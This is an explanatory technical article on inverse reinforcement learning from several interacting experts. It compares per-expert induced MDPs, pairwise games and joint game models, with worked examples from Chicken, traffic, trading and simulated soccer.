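# Inverse reinforcement learning from several interacting human experts: two-player models and joint game models

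## Learning goals from people who respond to one another

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward (a numerical score for outcomes) and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) covers applications including a remotely controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a human pilot, and the prediction of taxi routes. Researchers call the observed person an expert, even if they act imperfectly.

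Most work on inverse reinforcement learning deals with one expert at a time. People who share a road or a market take each other into account, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. Suppose a driver already on the freeway slows down. The driver may like large gaps, or may dislike them and expect the merging car to push in regardless. The recorded speeds and positions fit both explanations. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a model of how the drivers take one another into account, and must choose it before inferring any reward. The main options are a separate single-person problem for each expert, a separate two-player game for each pair, and one game for everybody.

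### One expert

IRL usually uses a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe a single expert. An MDP models one decision-maker acting over time in an environment that changes in response, and it has five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, such as the positions and speeds of the cars, and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets the weight of later rewards. For example, at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one.

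A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from state $s$ is the discounted reward that it earns on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. In IRL, the analyst has every part of the MDP except $R$, plus the expert's policy or a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and looks for the $R$ that best explains the expert's behavior. Many methods restrict the search to weighted sums of features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) suggests features for driving, such as whether the car has just collided and whether it is in the middle lane.

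Even this simple version has no unique answer. Take an MDP with one state and two actions, left and right, and an expert who always goes left. If the expert acts optimally, the analyst learns only that $R(\text{left}) \ge R(\text{right})$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 100 and 99. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, since a constant reward makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Further observations of the expert going left yield only the same inequality.

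Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" and gives the all-zero reward as an example. Algorithms therefore add a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Abbeel and Ng's rule chooses the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin, subject to a limit on the size of the weights. In the left-right example, with a weight on each action, that rule gives about 0.71 for left and −0.71 for right, however strongly or weakly the expert prefers left. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, but they prove that it finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert.

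### Why "optimal" stops working

With a second expert, the analyst can no longer rely even on the inequality. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach an intersection and each either swerves or goes straight. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) assigns a payoff of 1 to a driver who goes straight while the other swerves, and −1 to the one who swerves. Both drivers get 0 if they both swerve, and −10 if they both go straight and crash.

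The first driver's best action is to go straight if the second swerves, and to swerve if the second goes straight. Neither driver has an optimal action until the other's action is fixed. Fu and colleagues write that optimality "is not well-defined" once each agent has its own reward. The analyst instead needs a solution concept, which is a rule for predicting which combinations of behaviour to expect given everyone's rewards.

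The standard setting for such rules is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which extends the MDP to several players. It is a tuple

$$\big(n,\; S,\; A_1\times\dots\times A_n,\; P,\; R_1,\dots,R_n,\; \gamma\big)$$

with $n$ players who share the states $S$. At each step every player $i$ picks an action from $A_i$ at the same time as the others, and the list of their choices is the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The next state depends on the whole joint action, through $P(s'\mid s,a)$. So may each player's reward, $R_i(s,a)$. The game is general-sum when the rewards have no fixed relation to one another: they may agree, conflict, or agree in some states and conflict in others.

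Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games and proved that an equilibrium exists in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Fink later extended the proof to games with many players and general-sum rewards, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

A joint policy $\pi$ consists of all the players' policies, and $\pi_{-i}$ consists of all of them except player $i$'s. Player $i$'s value, $V_i^{\pi}(s)$, is defined as before with $R_i$ in place of $R$, but it now depends on what all the players do.

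### Three equilibria

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(s)\;\ge\; V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s)\quad\text{for every player } i,\text{ state } s\text{ and alternative policy }\pi_i'$$

In equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own policy. Deng and colleagues require this in every state and call the result a Markov perfect equilibrium. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, require it only on average over the starting states, which puts no direct constraint on behaviour in states the players never reach. They also measure how far a joint policy is from equilibrium by its Nash gap, or regret, which is the most any one player could gain by switching to a best response. In Chicken, the gap is 1 when both drivers swerve and 9 when both go straight.

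Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, which makes swerving and going straight worth the same to the other driver. One set of rewards can therefore allow several patterns of behaviour. *DIML* (2026) describes the converse problem, that many rewards fit one pattern of behaviour, as a central theme of the multi-agent literature.

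In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium drops that condition. Here $\pi$ is a distribution over joint actions, as if a mediator drew one and told each player only their own part. In a single stage, for every action $a_i$ that player $i$ may receive and every alternative $a_i'$, it satisfies

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_{-i}\mid a_i,s)\,\big[R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})-R_i(s,a_i',a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0$$

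In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from the action assigned to them. For example, in Chicken, a traffic light that tells one driver to go and the other to yield, choosing between them with equal probability, is a correlated equilibrium. It prevents the crashes that sometimes occur when the drivers randomize independently. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In a game with more than one stage, the long-run value of the joint action replaces the immediate reward in the formula: $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i^{\pi}(s')]$.

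Both concepts assume that people never make mistakes, which is a poor description of drivers. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium of noisy players and fitted it to data from several sets of experiments. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, write its most common form, the logit version, for a Markov game:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda_i\,\bar Q_i(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{b\in A_i}\exp\big(\lambda_i\,\bar Q_i(s,b)\big)},\qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

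Each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and correctly expects the others to do the same. The formula has to hold for all players at once because each player's $\bar Q_i$ depends on the others' policies. The parameter $\lambda_i$ measures precision. At $\lambda_i=0$ the player chooses at random, and as every player's precision grows without limit, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, if both drivers have the same $\lambda$ and behave alike, each goes straight 50% of the time at $\lambda=0$, about 22% at $\lambda=1$ and about 14% at $\lambda=5$. As $\lambda$ grows further, this share falls toward 10%, its value in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

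The inferred reward can depend heavily on the choice of solution concept. Suppose an analyst records each driver going straight 22% of the time, independently of the other, and knows every payoff except the cost of a crash. Under Nash equilibrium, the rate at which each driver goes straight must equal one divided by that cost, so the analyst infers a cost of about 4.5. Under quantal response with $\lambda=1$, the same record implies a cost of 10, and the analyst cannot tell from the record alone which figure is right.

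In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) conclude that the observer must know the solution concept in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. This seems slightly too strong. If the drivers in a log always take opposite actions, and which one yields varies at random, they are not choosing independently, which rules out Nash equilibrium for that state. But when the data fit several concepts, as in the crash example, the analyst does have to get the concept from outside the data.

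### The modelling choices

The analyst must choose who the players are as well as the solution concept. The table lists five options. In the first four, the analyst only observes, and in the last, the learning system acts alongside the person.

| Model | Input | Reward it returns | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others as part of the environment | One expert's states and actions; how the surroundings change | One function of the state and the expert's own action | The others behave like a fixed random process |
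| One induced problem per expert | Everybody's actions; an estimate of each expert's policy | One function per expert, usually of the state and that expert's own action | Each expert responds well to what the others actually do |
| One two-player game per pair | The joint actions of each pair; a solution concept | Two functions per pair, each over the pair's joint actions | People outside the pair matter little, or act as a fixed background |
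| One joint game | The joint actions of all experts; a solution concept | One function per expert, over everybody's joint actions | All the experts play one equilibrium of the same game |
| A game that includes the learner | The person's actions while the learner also acts; the learner's initial beliefs | An estimate of one reward that person and learner share | The person knows the reward and the learner does not |

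Ordinary IRL, in the first row, is sometimes the right choice. Lin and colleagues give the example of a financial market. When there are many traders, their individual moves tend to cancel out, so one trader can reasonably treat the rest as a random system. When a few traders dominate, as Lin and colleagues said was true of cryptocurrency at the time, each has to consider what the others might do, and a stochastic game is a better model.

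In the second row, the analyst also solves only single-person problems, but estimates the other experts' policies from data and solves one problem for each expert. Each problem is an induced MDP, the MDP that a player faces when everyone else's policy stays fixed.

In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Yu, Song and Ermon use the fourth model to infer rewards for all the agents in a Markov game. They say extending IRL to several agents is difficult because it involves more complex notions of rational behaviour. The last row comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot and a human both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is at the start.

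The terms "joint" and "general-sum" are easy to confuse, but the first describes which players share a model and the second describes how their rewards relate. Twenty people in one game with one common goal have a joint model with identical rewards, while every small game in a pairwise model can be general-sum. A joint model can also have only two players, as in the work of Lin and colleagues. With exactly two experts, the third and fourth rows of the table describe the same thing, so an experiment cannot show whether a joint model improves on a pairwise one. Testing that requires at least three experts and a situation in which the third expert changes how the other two deal with each other.

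### Why infer rewards at all

An analyst who only wants to reproduce the experts' behaviour can fit a policy directly to the recorded actions, a method called behavioural cloning. One reason to infer rewards instead is to explain the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs of mice that earned a reward by going to the same zone of an arena together. Over training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. A model that predicted the movements well would capture this pattern but not explain it. The inferred rewards suggest an explanation, since the leader's depended mainly on its own location, while the follower's rose sharply when it was close to its partner. The evidence is modest, because the study included only five pairs and allowed the inferred rewards to depend only on the two positions and the distance between them. It therefore could not have detected any other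 kind of motive.

Rewards should also help predict behavior when circumstances or partners change. Abbeel and Ng point out that copying an expert's path down a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in how the environment behaves can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward still applies. With several experts, a new partner is such a change. Fu and colleagues, however, argue that most inverse methods will do badly in new settings, because a reward that fits the old games perfectly may not determine what the expert would do against someone else. For example, if a driver's opponent has always gone straight, we can infer that the driver prefers yielding to crashing, but not what the driver would do if the other car yielded.

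The third use is to train systems that act among people, such as a car that must merge into traffic. Bergerault and colleagues give a strong reason not to rely on imitation alone for this. They show that a learned joint policy can match the experts' frequencies of states and actions exactly and still have a Nash gap proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about as large as the gap can be. The demonstrations don't show what to do in states the experts never visited, so the copied policy may do anything there, and a player who departs from the usual pattern can steer the game into those states and profit. An exact match does reproduce the experts' equilibrium if their play covers every state, but demonstrations of good driving seldom include collisions.

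With a reward function and a model of the environment, a designer can work out sensible behaviour in such states too, but this helps only if the reward is correct there. Zhang and colleagues warn that demonstrations give little information about rewards in states outside the data, where the estimates depend largely on the form of function the analyst chose. Extrapolating seems reasonable for something like a dislike of collisions, which drivers probably have on any road. It is much less safe for a flexible function, such as a large neural network, that merely fits the recorded states.

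## One single-agent problem per expert

An analyst can apply a single-expert method to several experts by inferring their rewards one at a time. When inferring one driver's reward, for example, the analyst treats the other drivers' behavior as a fixed part of the environment. This avoids solving a game, which is the computationally demanding part of most multi-agent methods, but it limits the situations in which the inferred rewards are reliable.

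### The induced MDP

Fu and colleagues define the transition probabilities and rewards of player $i$'s induced MDP, in which the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$ stay fixed, as

$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$$

$$R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

Both formulas average over what the others might do, weighting each possibility by how often they do it in that state. In Chicken, suppose the other driver goes straight 10% of the time. Going straight then earns $0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-10)=-0.1$ on average, and swerving also earns −0.1. If the other driver goes straight 22% of the time, the averages are −1.42 and −0.22, so swerving is better. Transition probabilities are averaged the same way. If a merging car pushes into a certain gap 70% of the time, forcing the driver behind to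 brake hard, then keeping speed leads to hard braking with probability 0.7 in that driver's induced MDP.

The induced MDP still includes the other players' behavior. An analyst who left out the merging car would see a driver slow down on an apparently clear road, and might conclude that the driver likes going slowly. In the induced MDP, the merging car explains why the driver slows down. The other players can also react to events, because the analyst fixes their policies and not their actions. For example, a merging driver with a fixed policy waits when the gap is small and goes when it is large. The model only rules out the merging driver changing policy in response to a change in the freeway driver's policy.

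Solving a separate single-agent problem for each expert, with the other experts' policies held fixed, loses nothing if the experts are playing a Nash equilibrium. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's policy is optimal in the MDP induced by the other players' fixed policies, so the analyst can check each expert separately.

Correlated equilibrium is harder to handle, because the formulas assume that the players choose independently in each state. With the traffic light in Chicken, an analyst who leaves the light out of the state would see each driver go straight half the time and calculate that going straight earns −4.5 on average and swerving −0.5. Both drivers would therefore appear to choose the worse action half the time. Adding the light's colour to the state fixes this, but the analyst has to know what the drivers use to coordinate.

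Averaging also loses information about the reward itself. In the example with the 10% driver, an average of −0.1 for going straight fits both the real game, where a crash earns −10 and going first earns 1, and a game where a crash earns −1 and going first earns nothing. If the partner is replaced by one who always goes straight, going straight earns −10 in the real game but −1 in the alternative. Fu and colleagues describe the reduction as recovering one row of the payoff table, or a weighted mixture of rows, corresponding to what the opponents did.

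### When a passive environment is enough

Ordinary IRL doesn't require an estimate of anyone else's policy. The analyst estimates transition probabilities from the record, and these estimates already include the other people's average influence. If the state includes everything the others react to, and their policies don't change, the estimated transitions are those of the induced MDP. The state often leaves out something important, such as the other people's holdings or plans. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Multi-Agent Inverse Learning Problems*, Lin considers the single-agent model valid only if there are no other adaptive agents or their interference is negligible.

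Lin and colleagues base their contrast between a market of many traders and one dominated by a few on a study of real trading. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues used a month of order records for a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index. About 10,000 accounts traded it on a typical day, and roughly half of them traded nine contracts or fewer. Yang and colleagues modelled each trader's problem as an MDP with 243 states. A state consisted of the trader's inventory and four measures of the imbalance between buy and sell orders, each at a high, neutral or low level. The trader could take 22 actions, which were to place or cancel an order in one of ten price ranges, or to buy or sell at the market price. The model represented other traders only through the order imbalances.

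Yang and colleagues wanted to recognise trading strategies, for instance to help regulators detect fraud, so they used the inferred rewards as features for a classifier. A related dissertation, *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, reports that such rewards identified traders with more than 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the rewards differ consistently between traders, but much weaker evidence that they describe what the traders wanted, because a misspecified model can also produce distinctive rewards for each trader.

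The number of accounts is also a rough guide to whether the others' actions cancel out. Yang and colleagues classified only accounts with high volume and low inventory as high-frequency traders, and on average only 38 accounts a day qualified. Actions also don't cancel out if many small traders react to the same news in the same direction.

In a market with a few dominant traders, a large holder might sell slowly because a rival would respond to a big sale by selling too. A passive model would include the tendency of prices to fall after big sales, and this may be enough to explain the holder's caution while the rival is there. But to predict what the holder does after the rival leaves or changes strategy, the analyst needs to separate the rival's behaviour from the rest of the market.

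### An early method: one linear program per expert

*Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems* (Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the analyst knows every agent's policy and that the policies form a Nash equilibrium. It shows that the analyst can then find each agent's reward independently, with a formulation very similar to Ng and Russell's for a single agent.

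Lin and colleagues write the method out as a linear program for two players. In the notation used earlier, and for an expert who takes a definite action $\pi_i(s)$ in each state, the analyst looks for the reward that solves

$$\max_{R_i}\;\sum_{s}\;\min_{a_i\neq \pi_i(s)}\big[V_i^{\pi}(s)-\bar Q_i(s,a_i)\big]-\lambda\lVert R_i\rVert_1$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_i^{\pi}(s)\ge \bar Q_i(s,a_i)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a_i$$

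Here $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the value of taking action $a_i$ once and then returning to the observed policy, averaged over what the others do. The constraints require that no such departure increase the expert's value, which makes the observed policy optimal in the induced MDP. Many rewards satisfy these constraints, so the first term of the objective favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best one by a wide margin, and the second favours rewards that are mostly zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Because the policies are known, $V_i^{\pi}$ and $\bar Q_i$ are linear in the reward, so standard software can solve the problem. The problem also needs a cap on the size of the rewards, since doubling them all would double the objective.

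The original method allowed rewards to depend only on the state, and Lin and colleagues extended it to rewards that also depend on actions. The method has a more basic problem when experts randomise. At an equilibrium, all the actions that an expert sometimes takes in a state must have the same value, like the two actions worth −0.1 in Chicken. The margin between them is zero under every reward that satisfies the constraints, so maximising it doesn't help the analyst choose among those rewards.

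Solving for each expert separately also discards anything the analyst knows about how the rewards are related. Reddy and colleagues treat cooperation as a special case in which all agents maximise one common reward, but separate programs may return different rewards for different agents. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) provides some evidence of how this can hurt the results. Two simulated players competed for a ball on a grid of 20 squares, and each tried to carry it into the other's goal. The analyst had to infer player A's reward from both policies and the rules of movement. One method treated player B as part of A's environment, with B's policy averaged in as above. The other used a joint model in which B's reward was the exact negative of A's.

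The joint model recovered rewards closer to the true ones. Lin, Beling and Cogill then compared the two methods' rewards in a version of the game where players could also shoot from a distance. An agent using the single-agent rewards played 5,000 rounds against one using the joint model's rewards. They repeated this for three sets of prior assumptions about the reward and three rules for how often a collision changed possession. Under two of the sets of assumptions, the agent with the joint model's rewards won every round that had a winner. Under the third, it won between 62% and 77%.

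They suggest that single-agent IRL cannot fully capture information about the equilibrium. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, at least when rewards depend only on the state. In that case, both methods derive the same constraints on A's reward from A's behaviour, but the joint model also derives constraints from B's behaviour. It can do this only because the two rewards are exact opposites, so B's behaviour is also evidence about A's reward. In a general-sum game at a Nash equilibrium, B's reward is a separate unknown, and B's choices do not constrain A's reward in this way. The soccer result is therefore good evidence for using known relations between rewards, but weak evidence for joint models in general.

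### IESAR

Fu and colleagues developed a more general version of the one-at-a-time approach, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction, or IESAR. It has three steps:

1. Estimate every expert's policy from the demonstrations, for example by behavioural cloning. In a one-shot game the analyst can skip this, because the recorded actions are enough to compute the averages.
2. Pick one expert, hold the others at their estimated policies, and run a single-agent IRL method on the induced MDP.
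3. Repeat the second step for each of the other experts.

IESAR makes a single pass through the experts. The reward inferred for one expert is not used to infer another's, so the analyst can work on all of them in parallel. A standard multi-agent method instead repeatedly proposes rewards for all the experts, solves the resulting game, compares the solution with the demonstrations and adjusts the rewards. IESAR avoids these repeated equilibrium computations, as well as the problem of deciding which equilibrium to compare with the data when a game has several.

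The second step can use any single-agent IRL method that has the utility matching property. A method matches utility to within $\varepsilon$ if every policy that is optimal for the learned reward earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's under each reward function in the class the analyst is considering. The all-zero reward fails this test because every policy is optimal for it, including policies that do very badly under other rewards.

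In their experiments, Fu and colleagues choose the reward's parameters $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le c}\;\max_{\pi_i}\;\big[R_\theta(\pi_i)-R_\theta(\pi_i^E)\big]$$

where $R_\theta(\pi_i)$ is the return of policy $\pi_i$ in the induced MDP and $\pi_i^E$ is the expert's policy. The computer alternates between improving a rival policy under the current reward and changing the reward to reduce the rival's advantage over the expert. The limit $c$ stops the parameters from growing without bound. Strictly speaking, a reward of zero also solves this problem, so the formula alone doesn't ensure utility matching. That depends on how the reward and the policy develop together during training.

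### What the reduction guarantees

Fu and colleagues first prove that the observed play is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the learned rewards, meaning that if those rewards were correct, no expert could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy alone. This follows from utility matching, applied to each expert with the other experts' policies held fixed. The result covers every Markov game, but it is modest because all-zero rewards would satisfy it too.

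Fu and colleagues prove a stronger result about the true rewards. Suppose the experts' play is within $\delta$ of an equilibrium of a one-shot game. The analyst infers a reward for each player and computes a policy that is optimal for that reward against the observed opponents. These policies together form an equilibrium under the true rewards to within $2N\varepsilon+\delta$, where $N$ is the number of players. The class of candidate rewards must be large enough to include every averaged reward that the players could face.

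The factor of $N$ comes from replacing the experts with their learned versions one at a time. Each replacement changes a player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, so replacing all $N$ experts changes it by at most $N\varepsilon$. The payoff from that player's best deviation changes by at most $(N-1)\varepsilon$, because it depends only on what the opponents do. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and perfect experts, the bound is 0.04 for two players and 0.4 for twenty. The actual error may be much smaller.

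The third result deals with mistakes in the estimated policies. Suppose the estimate for each player differs from the true policy by at most $c$ in every state, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions). If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, utility matching holds to within

$$\varepsilon+\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,N\,c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

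The error is linear in the number of players because each estimated policy can go wrong separately. It is quadratic in $1/(1-\gamma)$ because mistakes accumulate, since a wrong action leads to a different state, which affects everything afterwards. With two players, rewards of at most 1 and $c=0.01$, the added term is 4 at $\gamma=0.9$, where returns cannot exceed 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 400, while returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

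The assumption about $c$ is also hard to verify because it applies to every state, including ones that never occur in the demonstrations. An analyst can only measure how well the estimated policies fit the states that do occur.

### Why the stronger guarantee fails in longer games

The guarantee about true rewards requires that players cannot influence each other's dynamics. Fu and colleagues say this is always true in a one-shot game and rarely true in a Markov game. In a one-shot game, a change in the others' policies changes only a player's averaged reward, and utility matching still holds because it covers every reward in the class. In a Markov game, the same change also affects which states the player reaches, and utility matching applies only to the MDP induced by the original experts.

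For example, suppose two firms keep their prices high because each would respond to a price cut with a long price war. The state includes who cut prices first, and the record contains only high prices. In firm B's induced MDP, firm A never cuts first, so no action by B leads to a state in which A has done so. B's learned policy can therefore take any action in those states without affecting B's return. If it keeps the price high, A can undercut B without starting a price war. Each learned policy is still good against the original partner, but the two together are then not an equilibrium under the true rewards.

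IESAR shares this weakness with policies copied directly from the record. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that in some games no method using only recorded data can guarantee a Nash gap smaller than order $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with the transition probabilities. One remedy is to ask the experts what they would do in the states missing from the record. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with two interactive algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, that can reduce the Nash gap.

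Some games don't have this problem. Bergerault and colleagues study experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. An example is bidding one's true valuation in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. With such experts, if the copied policies have an average error of $\varepsilon_{BC}$ on the states that the experts visit, the Nash gap is at most of order $n\,\varepsilon_{BC}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Drivers and firms setting prices usually need to consider what others will do, so this result would not cover them.

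A method can also keep one problem per expert without holding the others' policies fixed. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) estimates what each team member believes about the others' rewards as the task goes on. It then infers each member's reward separately, assuming that the member responds well to teammates as he or she imagines them. This makes more sense for people who are still getting to know each other, but the analyst must infer beliefs as well as rewards.

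### The Keep-Away test

Fu and colleagues tested IESAR on a Markov game called Keep-Away, where their stronger guarantee does not apply. One simulated player tries to reach a landmark while an adversary tries to push that player away. The first player's reward is higher when it is closer to the landmark. The adversary's reward is higher when the first player is farther from the landmark and when the adversary is closer to it. Each game lasts 25 steps and starts from random positions. The experts were neural-network policies trained against each other until they were close to equilibrium.

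The comparison included behavioural cloning and MA-GAIL, which trains all the players together so that a classifier cannot distinguish their behaviour from the demonstrations. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs. The regret figures use the true rewards.

| | Expert | Copying | MA-GAIL | IESAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret | 0.011 ± 0.013 | 0.032 ± 0.038 | 0.033 ± 0.026 | 0.067 ± 0.063 |
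| First player's return | −3.84 ± 0.049 | −3.87 ± 0.143 | −3.94 ± 0.022 | −6.50 ± 1.90 |
| Adversary's return | 0.045 ± 0.035 | −0.030 ± 0.142 | 0.155 ± 0.132 | −0.122 ± 1.66 |

Fu and colleagues call the three methods "roughly equivalent". This is reasonable for regret. IESAR's figure is twice the others', but the runs varied a lot and random policies had a regret of 41.3. However, they overlook the first player's return, which was −6.50 with IESAR and −3.84 for the expert, a gap too large to attribute to chance over ten runs. IESAR clearly learned most of the task, since random play earned −37.5, but copying and MA-GAIL both came much closer to the expert.

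A player can have low regret and a poor return if the learned pair has settled into a different equilibrium, where the first player does worse but cannot improve alone. Alternatively, the regret figures may be too low. Fu and colleagues estimated regret by training each policy further and measuring the improvement, and they acknowledge that the estimate depends on the quality of the training procedure. If the procedure got stuck, a player with plenty of room to improve would seem to have almost none. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

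The test gives no reason to prefer IESAR to plain copying for reproducing the experts' play in the same game. With new partners, the form of the reward matters. In the same paper's auction experiments, a one-parameter reward transferred well to new opponents, but a neural-network reward did not. Keep-Away may also have been a favourable setting, because its random starting positions presumably meant that the demonstrations covered the playing area broadly, whereas the price-war problem arises in states that the experts never visit. Fu and colleagues leave open which properties of a Markov game allow the method to work well.

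## A separate two-player game for each pair of experts

Solving a separate problem for each expert means holding the other experts' policies fixed. The pairwise model instead treats each pair of experts as players in a two-player game, where each responds to the other. It assumes that one expert's action affects another in the same way whatever a third expert is doing. This assumption is often nearly true, but it fails in some ordinary situations, and the model can fit the recorded behavior well even then.

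### The model

With $n$ experts there are $n(n-1)/2$ games, one for each pair, so three experts need 3 games, ten need 45 and twenty need 190. In each game, the analyst chooses a solution concept and infers two rewards, $R_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)$ for expert $i$ and $R_{ji}(s,a_j,a_i)$ for expert $j$. Each expert therefore has $n-1$ reward functions, one for each partner. To predict what an expert will do when several partners are present, the analyst has to combine these functions, most simply by adding them.

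The analyst must also decide how to treat the other $n-2$ people. The simplest option is to leave them out, so that the state describes only the pair. Another is to freeze them by adding their recorded positions or actions to the state and assuming that the pair's actions would not change them. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, describe earlier driving studies that froze even the partner, running IRL separately for each driver and taking the other driver's recorded path as given. Freezing works for explaining a past record, but to predict what the pair will do next, the analyst first needs to know what the frozen people will do.

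The third option is to average over the others, as in an induced MDP, but with two players free to choose instead of one:

$$R_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)=\sum_{a_{-ij}}R_i(s,a_i,a_j,a_{-ij})\prod_{k\neq i,j}\pi_k(a_k\mid s)$$

Here $a_{-ij}$ lists the actions of everyone outside the pair. The analyst averages the transition probabilities in the same way.

### The case for pairs

The argument for the pairwise model is that people mostly interact with those near them, two-player games are easy to solve and interpret, and data on pairs are plentiful.

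Some of the best evidence on locality comes from robot planning. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (Qiu, Ouano and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to use everyone's recent movements to select the players one agent needs to consider. In simulated games with 4, 10 and 20 agents, the network kept between 1.3 and 2.9 players on average, including the agent itself. On recordings of real pedestrians, with ten agents, it kept 1.3 to 1.5 on average, so at least half the time it kept nobody else. Predictions for the pedestrians using only the selected players were still slightly better than those from the game with all ten agents.

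This supports small games more than it supports pairs, because an average of 2.9 players means the selected game often had three or more. In the simulations, Qiu and colleagues also defined each agent's cost function as a sum of pair terms that shrink quickly with distance, so three-way effects could not occur. Agents also passed closer to others when they ignored some of them. When an agent planned its path among nine others, its closest approach averaged 0.57 metres if it considered everyone and about 0.50 metres if it used the network's selection.

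Experiments on walking show how an interaction can be local without being pairwise. In *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human 'flocking'*, people walked with virtual neighbours. Their final heading shifted by about 9.6° when the neighbours were 1.8 metres away and by 5.2° at 8 metres. The influence seemed to fade faster within a crowd, where nearer people partly hide those behind them. The number of neighbours had no detectable effect on heading, which suggests that walkers average over the people they see. If so, each neighbour has less influence when another joins. A fixed reward term for each pair cannot represent that change, or the way a person who blocks the view can weaken the link between two others.

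*Deciphering Interactions in Moving Animal Groups* notes that researchers often assume group interactions split into pairs. It cites work that found this assumption invalid for pedestrians in crowds and for groups of three golden shiners, a kind of fish. Its own data on small groups of fish did fit a pair model with parameters measured on two fish, but the model also needed an overall normalising factor. These studies are of movement and don't infer rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about the pairwise game model.

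The second premise, that two-player games are easy, is mostly right. The running time of the solver that Qiu and colleagues used grows with the cube of the number of players. At that rate, a ten-player game takes about 125 times as long as one two-player game, while the 45 pair games take 45 times as long. The small games are also easier to interpret. If two drivers can each go or wait, there are four possible outcomes, and an analyst can check the inferred reward for each one against common sense.

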